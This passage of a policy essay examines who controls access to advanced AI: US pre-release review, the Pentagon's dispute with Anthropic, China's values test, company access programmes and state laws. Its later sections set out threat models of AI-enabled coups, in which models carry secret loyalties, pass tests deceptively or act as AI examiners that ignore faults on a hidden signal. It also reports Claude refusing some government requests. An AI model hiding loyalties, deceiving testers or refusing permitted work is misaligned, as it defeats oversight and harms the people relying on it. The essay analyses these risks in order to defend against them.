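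The government soon used stronger powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company had to withdraw them until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned an open launch. By 8 July the administration had approved an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In early November The Information reported that they were still refusing to release information about it.

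The security case for an early look is strong. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company itself limited access to the model. If a company releases such a model to everyone on the same day, criminals can start using it immediately, while a hospital may need weeks to fix the flaws the model finds. A head start gives defenders time to fix them, and the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to these tools. Some secrecy also makes sense, because developers could use a published test to work out how to score just below the threshold.

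In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, Kristian Stout praises the order for treating AI as a security issue without requiring a permit for every model. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the system, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Critics object mainly that nobody outside the government can tell what a developer has to do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 release, argued that the order had created an involuntary licence and that even the administration did not seem to know its requirements. In October, Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has seen it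 and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Londono's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free speech. These critics have very different politics, so their shared complaint is hard to dismiss as partisan.

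The choice of trusted partners deserves more attention than the NSA's test, because a second team could measure a model's hacking ability again, while the order has no criteria for deciding whom to trust. Just Security pointed out that the 30 days run before release to trusted partners, not before release to the public, so a model could in theory stay with those partners indefinitely. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which the government gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuses the Democrats. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders might not find out if it did.

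Industry capture is possible too. The order directs agencies to design the framework with AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order. Lawfare found this curious, since the order could not compel them to do anything. Stout warned that the process might come to favour established firms.

The delays have been short so far, with Anthropic's models unavailable for 19 days and OpenAI waiting 12 days for a broad launch. Delays this short are consistent both with a sincere security check and with a government that wanted to show developers what might happen if they refused a "voluntary" request. Developers would struggle to challenge such pressure in court, because export-control law exempts most decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

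### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American military began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The government vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

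That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The principle behind the request was reasonable, because elected leaders and the law should decide how a country fights, and a private supplier should not have a veto. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He offered to help the military move to another supplier.

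On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The first threat, which treats Claude as too dangerous to use, is hard to reconcile with the second, which treats it as too important to lose.

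Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that summarises the later appeal ruling.

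OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcement. Altman said the contract also reflected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful" wording that Anthropic rejected. The different treatment of the two companies is suspicious but does not prove bias, because they had not agreed to the same terms.

### Two laws and two courts

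Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on the same day in March, and the two courts reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
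| Other actions under review | Trump's ban for all agencies and Hegseth's ban for contractors | None |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

Both rulings can stand because each court reviewed a different designation and neither has to follow the other. Under the 2018 Act, a company has 60 days to take its case to the D.C. Circuit, and no other court can hear it (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Challenges under the other statute go to the ordinary federal courts. Lin's ruling lifted the ban covering all agencies and the boycott by contractors, but the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

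The courts nevertheless disagree about the government's motives. Lin found that the entire official justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the military had installed it. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it had lost "trust" in Anthropic because of the company's hostile statements to the press.

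Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, telling it "we are very close here", and was discussing work on Mythos. A government that feared sabotage would hardly do that. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but held that it had gone much further and violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Government lawyers had argued at a July hearing that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect like ordinary hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). This is true, but it applies equally to models from Anthropic's rivals.

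In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that the exclusion was about security. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. Anthropic and the military had also disputed whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas worried that a model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. He found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

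The majority's fear of unexpected refusals is reasonable, but the best-known refusals are weak evidence for it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not the one for national security users. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed restrictions, which were promises in a contract.

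Much of the Washington case depended on what "supply chain risk" means. The 2018 Act covers the danger that someone might sabotage a system or otherwise "manipulate" it in order to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The majority read "manipulate" as to control skilfully and "deny" as to decline to allow. Neither definition requires bad intentions, so the majority looked at "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

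Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written the Act to stop hostile people who subvert systems by deception. At the May hearing she had said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk merely for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. For example, a satellite company might publicly insist on a contract that limits who sees its pictures. The Pentagon could refuse to buy from the company under any reading of the Act, but under the majority's it might also be able to label the company a danger to national security.

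The majority turned the Act into a conduct rule, but in this case Anthropic would have been safer if the government had needed to prove bad intentions. The majority's rule is broad enough to cover open and lawful behaviour. Hegseth also applied it to a company he was negotiating with, so the examiner was a party to the dispute.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would normally set aside the September judgment.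 The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, so the finding of retaliation could also change.

### Ideological neutrality in federal purchasing

On 23 July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model's answers to be accurate and to indicate uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

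The government could cite Google, which in 2024 stopped its Gemini chatbot from producing pictures of people after it showed some historical figures as the wrong race. A government also has a good reason to avoid software that distorts facts, and it has more freedom in choosing what to buy than in telling companies what they may publish.

But the order's main example of a biased ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, which Trump's opponents tend to support. It gives no example from the right. A developer could easily conclude that officials would look harder for left-wing bias than for right-wing bias. The standard is also vague. If a user asks whether a tax cut was fair, people on both sides may see a balanced answer as biased against them.

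The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance is more modest than the order. Agencies mostly ask for documents, such as the developer's rules for users and a description of how the model works and where it fails. They also need a way for users to report bad answers, and can ask for more about training and testing. These rules are largely about disclosure, so an agency can check compliance without deciding what neutrality means. Each agency applies the rules to its own contracts, and a supplier can use the usual procedures for contract disputes. The order also lets the government charge a supplier for the cost of removing a model if it ends the contract because the supplier broke the principles.

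There is no good evidence that officials used the neutrality rule to exclude Anthropic. In August 2025, a month after the order, the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government. When Trump later called the company "woke", the Pentagon used supply-chain laws against it rather than the neutrality rule. A rule like this could still influence developers without excluding anyone. A company might quietly change its model's answers for all users to protect its federal sales, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell this from an ordinary update.

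### China's test of socialist values

China tests what models say much more directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to "uphold core socialist values". The twelve official values include patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. The rules also prohibit content that might undermine the state or the socialist system. They don't cover models that companies use only internally or for research.

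Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company has to assess it and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A national technical standard describes the assessment:

| Test | Questions the company prepares | Questions in the sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model give acceptable answers? | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | 90% acceptable |
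| Does it refuse forbidden questions? | At least 500 | At least 300 | 95% refused |
| Does it answer permitted questions? | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The questions cover 31 risks, eight of which come under core socialist values. Others concern discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets, which many democracies also regulate. The last test includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. The model has to give answers the authorities accept, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses to discuss these subjects.

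Officials also test models themselves before registering them. Someone at one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for no clear reason, asked other companies for advice, and passed months later. As in Louisiana, the examiner could withhold part of the standard. But companies could share what they learned, which makes this test easier to prepare for than an oral examination.

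The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 346 by March 2025 and more than 600 by November 2025. Companies can therefore pass in large numbers, but the regulator does not publish how many it refuses, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. As in Hong Kong, the number of refusals would also understate the test's effect, because companies can remove unacceptable answers before applying. The AI rules have no appeal procedure of their own. A company could try China's general procedures for challenging official decisions, but institutions under the Communist Party would then have to overrule a regulator that protects the party.

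China's government designed its system to protect its own ideology and openly admits this, so it is a poor example of a neutral test that someone later captured. It shows that a state can apply a political test to AI on a large scale while its companies still produce very capable models. Examiners can question a model thousands of times, which they could never do with a candidate for office. This makes the test more consistent than an interview, including when the government uses it to censor.

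### Companies as gatekeepers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public for the time being. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Its partners at launch were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

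Anthropic chose companies such as Apple and Microsoft mainly because of what they control. A flaw in their software can affect hundreds of millions of people, so giving them a head start does a lot of good. What a company controls is also much easier to check than whether it has good character, since facts such as Microsoft making Windows are public knowledge.

The choice still let a private company decide who could defend themselves first. A small software firm, a foreign government or a hospital that Anthropic left out had no outside body to appeal to. Of the companies it chose, Amazon and Google were major investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to invest. Any sensible list of important software companies would probably include all four, so their inclusion doesn't show favouritism. But favouritism would be easier to rule out if Anthropic had published a scoring system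 and let an independent group apply it.

OpenAI has admitted many more people through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it began in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity to use models for security work that the ordinary safeguards might block, and companies can apply for access for whole teams. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it offered some of them a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work.

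Checking identity is a weak test of intentions, because a criminal may have a valid passport and a real job. It is useful because, if someone misuses the model, OpenAI knows who they are and can cut off their access or report them. Britain's rules for senior bankers rely on a similar idea. Responding after misuse works less well when a single use of a model could cause a disaster, which is a good reason to give fewer people access to the most dangerous systems.

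Company gates and government gates have also started to merge. OpenAI gave officials the names of its first GPT-5.6 partners, and Executive Order 14409 has developers and the government choose trusted partners together. Government involvement gives the public some protection against a company that favours its investors or customers, but it also lets the government favour its friends through a company's decision, for which officials might not have to answer.

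### Proven abuse, suspicion and secrecy

The gates differ a great deal in how much outsiders can learn about them.

| Gate | Standard | Who decides | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review before release | Secret test of hacking ability | NSA director, with other officials | No duty to publish | None under the order |
| Pentagon exclusion under the 2018 Act | Power to "manipulate" or "deny" a system's operation | Secretary of War | Memorandum, now in court records | D.C. Circuit |
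| Federal purchasing | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Each agency | Given to the supplier | Contract disputes |
| Chinese registration | Socialist values and other content rules | Internet regulator | List of services that pass | General procedures only |
| Project Glasswing | Control of important software | Anthropic | General explanation | None outside the company |
| OpenAI's trusted access | Identity and legitimate security work | OpenAI | General criteria | None outside the company |

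Only the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has led a court to find abuse. Judge Lin had internal emails, a record of the February meeting and the government's own concessions, which is far more evidence than most victims of a captured test can get. The finding of retaliation is serious, but higher courts may still overturn it, since the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar claim a month later.

The export controls on Mythos and Fable are a suspected case of capture. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court when it imposed them, so it may have had a motive to harm the company. But Mythos was dangerous, and the government restored access within three weeks. It also delayed OpenAI, which had cooperated with the Pentagon, and a campaign against Anthropic alone would not explain that.

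The main complaint about the unpublished framework and Anthropic's choice of partners is secrecy. A secret gate may still be fair, and publishing a standard doesn't guarantee fairness, as China's openly political one shows. But secrecy prevents anyone from noticing when a fair gate starts to change. The US government could reduce this problem without revealing its hacking test by publishing the dates on which it receives each model, designates it and clears it for release. People could then see if officials held one company's models for months but cleared a rival's equally capable models in days, and demand an explanation.

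## Limiting control of AI without judging anyone's values

Banks often require two employees to open a vault, so that a thief on the staff can't empty it alone. The bank doesn't have to find out which employees are honest. Rules for advanced AI could follow the same principle by limiting what any one person or organisation can do with it, since anyone who controls it might misuse it.

### Democracy as a defence against capture

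The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *The Power of the Multitude*, accepts much of the evidence that voters are ignorant and thinks that democracy's defenders have answered it badly. Some of them rely on the Condorcet jury theorem, which assumes that voters decide independently, although real voters influence one another. Under that assumption, if 10,001 voters each have a 51% chance of choosing correctly, the majority will choose correctly about 98% of the time. The theorem also implies that electorates of millions would almost never make a mistake, which is implausible.

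Bagg's own argument is that democracy makes it harder for one faction to capture the state and use it at everyone else's expense, and that this is valuable even if voters know very little. He thinks this protection depends on competitive elections, universal suffrage and a state strong enough to restrain private power, and he defends each against a different critic.

The political theorist Daniel Bell proposes choosing a country's top leaders by merit instead of by election, in an improved version of China's system. Bagg replies that "merit" is so vague in politics that leaders could promote their supporters at every level and call them the best candidates. Elected politicians also try to entrench themselves, but because they might lose the next election, they don't want to create dangerous powers that their opponents could inherit. An organised opposition can also resist them, as can lawyers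 and journalists who believe in the rules. Bell relies mainly on the moral education of leaders, which Bagg doubts can hold out forever against political self-interest.

Bagg thinks Brennan's voter tests would be easier to abuse than electoral boundaries. A party that redraws boundaries still has to put every voter in some district, but one that writes the test can remove opponents from the electorate, and more of them after each election. Bagg also expects little benefit from a test that nobody abused. People mostly vote for the party that people like them support, and better information tends to help them defend what they already believe. A test would therefore mainly exclude groups that already have little power.

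Somin would prefer a smaller government, with fewer decisions for voters to get wrong. Bagg agrees that some limits on government make capture harder, but others protect private power. Between 1897 and 1937, the US Supreme Court repeatedly overturned redistributive laws that large majorities wanted, which benefited wealthy industrialists. If a government can't restrain rich people and companies, they may grow strong enough to capture it. Limits on officials alone would leave AI developers free to become that strong.

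Brennan thinks that nobody can know whether voter tests would work until someone tries them. Bagg answers that we already know enough about politicians to expect them to abuse the tests. His argument is convincing about the danger but less convincing about the benefits, since he grants that political knowledge may improve votes a little. He also concedes that a meritocracy without elections might sometimes govern better than a democracy, and that elites have substantially captured many existing democracies. He claims only that the alternatives are more dangerous. This claim is hard to test because countries with competitive elections usually have independent courts and a free press too.

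The argument is also difficult to apply to AI. A state can safely give everybody a vote because one person can do almost no harm with it, but one person with a copy of a model that can design a deadly virus might kill millions of people. Bagg's argument supports dividing control of AI among people who can check one another, but it doesn't show that everyone should have access.

### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

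In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a few people could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. The likeliest culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Three developments would help them:

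- AI workers could be openly loyal to one leader. A president who wants to break the law today needs soldiers and officials to obey, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that put the president's orders above the law would not.
- AI could have secret loyalties. A chief executive could have AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors. The army might then buy systems that behave well in every test but later obey someone outside the chain of command.
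- A few people could have exclusive access to the best AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and their leaders could demand a version without the usual safeguards.

These developments reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI has no employee left who might refuse to insert a secret loyalty or who might tell a journalist about it.

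Much of this reasoning concerns systems that did not exist when Forethought published it in April 2025. Researchers had trained models to hide their aims until a chosen moment, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. The argument doesn't depend on many people wanting to be dictators, though. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that some leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity came along. Such a person could honestly pass a character test years earlier, so it makes sense to prevent the opportunity.

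### Usage rules, audits and several suppliers

Forethought wants AI developers to write rules against coups into their model specs, the documents that describe how a company's models should behave. Under these rules, models should obey the law and refuse to help anyone evade the company's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Forethought also wants governments to make sure that no single person can command enough military AI to stage a coup, for example by requiring several senior officials to approve orders. Government AI should not serve a political party's interests.

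Most of these are conduct rules, but some require judgement. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each insist that the other is breaking the law, and a model instructed to follow the law would have to pick a side. Overcautious rules would also get in the way of ordinary work and give leaders an excuse to remove them.

Auditors looking for secret loyalties in a model would need access to its internal workings and training data, and ideally to the code and logs. Companies could also make tampering harder by having different teams control different stages of training. They could store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that a mismatch would reveal any later change to the model.

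Armed forces should develop their systems with AI from several independent companies, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI doesn't spread to every drone and robot. Systems from rival developers could also monitor one another. A single national AI project would remove this protection, although it might reduce racing and make theft harder. Forethought would avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

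### Could leaders fill the safeguards with their allies?

A leader could use the fear of a coup as an excuse to take control. They might put allies in charge of supervising AI companies, remove staff they call disloyal, or rush to build the strongest system before a rival does. Most of Forethought's proposals are open to this abuse because they rely on auditors, and someone has to appoint those auditors.

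Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. It hopes others would resist, because a government can't rewrite a contract alone and nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a contract may achieve little, since the Pentagon could exclude the company and turn to OpenAI. Someone already close to winning also has little reason to support rules that would bind the winner.

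Giving political opponents a say in choosing the overseers would be a stronger defence. Bagg cites the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, who argue that dividing power between parties matters more than dividing it between branches of government. A Congress controlled by the president's own party may not check the president at all. Forethought similarly wants developers to share information with legislators from every major party. A president might still bully or bribe those legislators but could not appoint them. This defence requires a real opposition, so it would do little in a country like China.

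### How many people should share power?

Concentrated power could do harm even if the people holding it meant well. Rulers whose companions all depend on them may never hear a forceful argument against their own moral views. A more varied group is more likely to include someone who notices what the others have missed, and its members can bargain over what each cares about most. But a larger group finds it harder to agree and is more likely to include someone very destructive.

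Suppose that one person in 10,000 has unusually good values and would act on them, and that one in a million would do something catastrophic. If *n* people chosen at random share power, the probability that at least one of them is of a given type is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the proportion of that type in the population.

| People sharing power | Chance of including someone unusually good | Chance of including someone catastrophic |
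|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

One estimate based on models of this sort puts the best number at between 10,000 and one million people, and perhaps higher once other considerations are included. The inputs are mostly guesses. In the same estimate, people with the right values and commitment could be as common as one in four or as rare as one in a million. People who seize power together would also not be a random sample, since a thousand employees of one company probably have much more similar values than a thousand strangers.

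The model also assumes that one destructive person can do terrible damage alone. If important actions require other people's approval, a society can include more people at less risk. Certification could make the problem worse even if it worked as intended, because examiners who pass only people whose values they approve of would narrow the range of views among those in power.

### What American state laws leave to discretion

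In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious bill on frontier AI. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53, which became law in 2025, as much narrower and focused on transparency. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The developer itself defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous. California's enforcement clause (2025) allows penalties if the developer breaks its plan.

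Officials have little room to favour one company over another. But developers set much of their own standard, so a company that promises little can comply more easily than one that makes detailed promises. Publishing the plans partly offsets this, because outsiders can compare them and a developer has to justify any major change within 30 days. However, developers may redact trade secrets and security details.

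Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53. They argue that AI changes so quickly that a government could lock in a bad rule by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. They want the state to trust companies to manage risks at first, while it collects evidence and has public bodies check the companies' claims. They think California needs more capacity to check them. The contributors' careers show how small the pool of experts is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the study, works at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined the state office that receives developers' risk assessments.

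New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement naming its major owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. These conditions resemble a licence, but the Act lists no grounds for officials to reject a company they distrust. Officials can add reporting requirements, however, so their discretion could grow.

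Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent, suitably experienced auditor every year from 2028. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the auditor will check whether the developer followed its own plan and assess its internal controls. But the developer hires the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The developer also decides what to redact before sending the report to the state, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

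Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) observe in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law calls for a profession that doesn't exist yet, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others. Those changes may be sensible, but they mean the industry helped define who can audit it.

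Enforcement depends heavily on each state's attorney general. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private lawsuits, so an attorney general who is friendly to a company could choose not to enforce them. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would impose penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have the government license the auditors.

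The state laws could miss the danger that Forethought describes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, like New York's law, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. New York's definition covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. A bloodless coup that a chief executive planned with an obedient model might not fit any of these.

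### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal to require independent testing of the most powerful models. Quartz (2026) reported that the government would gain legal authority to block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks. A federal law would override state laws only on frontier safety, leaving states free to regulate matters such as child protection, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

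In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

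Anthropic had an interest in making its own models hard to block. It also had good reason to distrust officials' discretion, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models without going to court first. Under the leaked bill, an official who wanted to punish a critic would need evidence that could persuade a judge, and the same protection would cover Anthropic's rivals.

The word "imminent" is the rule's weakness. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may not pose an imminent risk until a terrorist starts using it, and by then it may be too late. The developer also holds most of the evidence the government would need. A better rule might let officials delay a release for a few days, but make them persuade a court if they want to extend the delay. Judges would still have discretion over what counts as a catastrophic risk, but they would have to give reasons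 that a higher court could review.

### Why some exclusion is still necessary

Spreading access to AI also spreads the ability to do harm with it, including the biological attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Threats of retaliation work poorly against people who don't mind dying. Governments could instead control the laboratory supplies needed for such attacks, but this might require watching every laboratory in the world. This risk is a decisive objection to open access to the most dangerous abilities.

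It does not follow that one person or organisation should have sole access. Forethought recommends different degrees of sharing for different abilities:

- Very few people should have access to AI that designs weapons, and several government bodies should oversee them.
- AI that is good at hacking should go first to people who protect critical systems. Several parties should monitor them to check that they fix flaws instead of exploiting them.
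- A developer's employees and auditors should all have access to AI that does AI research, so that nobody can secretly build something the others don't understand.
- AI that gives strategic advice should usually be available to everyone. If that is too dangerous, representatives of all political parties should still have it.

Most of these rules select people by their job or position, which is easier to check than their character. It is fairly easy, for example, to confirm that a company runs a power grid. But someone still has to decide which jobs qualify, and an employer would be reckless to let a known spy work on biological weapons. Background checks are therefore still needed, but much less depends on them. Suppose 2% of the staff who pass would misuse a dangerous model. If the model runs only when two independently chosen staff members approve, the chance that both would misuse it is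 0.04%, or one in 2,500. The protection is much weaker if one boss picks both people.

A government also needs considerable power to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. It would have to find secret data centres and shut them down, and it could use the surveillance this requires against its opponents. Courts and opposition parties therefore need to oversee the enforcers as well as the developers.

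### Four designs compared

The table compares screening individuals, licensing developers, relying on private certifiers, and combining conduct rules with divided control.

| Part of the test | Certified persons | Licensed developers | Private certifiers | Conduct rules with divided control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Good character | Evidence that a model is safe | Published safety and security standards | Specific duties, and limits on what anyone can do alone |
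| Measurement | Questionnaires, interviews, past behaviour | Tests of models | Yearly audits | Logs, incident reports and audits |
| Examiner | A panel | A government agency | A firm that the developer picks | Several bodies, including auditors and courts |
| Who appoints the examiner | Whoever sets up the panel | Usually the head of government | A commission licenses the firms | Rival parties and institutions each choose some |
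| Appeal | Difficult, because character is hard to prove | Courts, sometimes with limited powers | The commission, or another certifier | Courts, with officials having to prove a breach |
| Most likely failure | Only the ruler's allies pass | Favouritism, or an agency too close to the industry | Lenient certifiers | Weak rules, or leaders who ignore them |

Conduct rules with divided control look best on most rows of the table, partly because nobody has yet built the whole system, so its faults have not shown up in practice. The state laws impose some of the duties but do little to stop a chief executive from having exclusive access to a company's best model. Dividing control also slows decisions, which could be harmful during an attack.

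Licensing works better against a model that would be dangerous as soon as it was released, because a fine would come too late. A government could combine the two approaches by testing such models before release and requiring officials to defend any refusal in court. Adding a character test for developers would help much less, because it would bring back the vaguest standard in the table.

### How AI differs from the historical cases

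Only a few organisations can train the most capable models, so outsiders would struggle to prove bias with statistics. Investigators discovered the rigged draw in Plaquemines Parish because they had 2,384 cards to count. If an agency approves four AI developers and refuses a fifth, five decisions are too few to show much about whether it was fair. People would have to judge the agency's reasons for the refusal, so it would need to publish them. On the other hand, unlike most of the people Louisiana turned away, a large AI company can afford lawyers and get the attention of journalists.

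AI also changes much faster than the things these tests examined in the past. England kept its sacramental test for a century and a half, but a yearly audit of an AI company may describe a model the company has already replaced. Legal thresholds therefore need frequent updating. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Because the department can only recommend changes, it cannot redefine who is covered, but updates take longer.

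Mistakes may be permanent. Louisiana's Black voters eventually got help from outside the state, but such help might never come if AI replaced the soldiers and officials who provide it. The risk of permanent harm is a good reason to stop a doubtful release in advance, but also not to give one official sole power to decide. Forethought wants the safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

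AI could also run many of the examinations, putting the same 10,000 questions to every model and keeping a complete record of the answers. That kind of record would have quickly exposed Winnice Clement's double standard. But whoever trained the AI examiner could bias every result at once, whereas Louisiana needed the cooperation of registrars across the state, and for a while Clement refused to cooperate.

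A developer with a large lead would be especially hard to examine. Its own audits would be unreliable, since the AI systems that ran them might share the secret loyalty they were looking for, and outsiders with weaker AI might miss it. A digital fingerprint can show that nobody has altered an AI examiner since its approval, but not that it was free of secret loyalties when approved. Testers could include models with known faults among those it examines and count how many it misses. This would expose an examiner that often overlooks faults, though perhaps not one that ignores them only when it receives a secret signal.

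Examiners from several rival developers would be harder to corrupt, as long as they did not all descend from the same model. Someone would still have to choose them and settle their disagreements. If a president or a leading developer did this alone, they could replace an examiner whose results they disliked, as Louisiana's governor did when he fired Clement.
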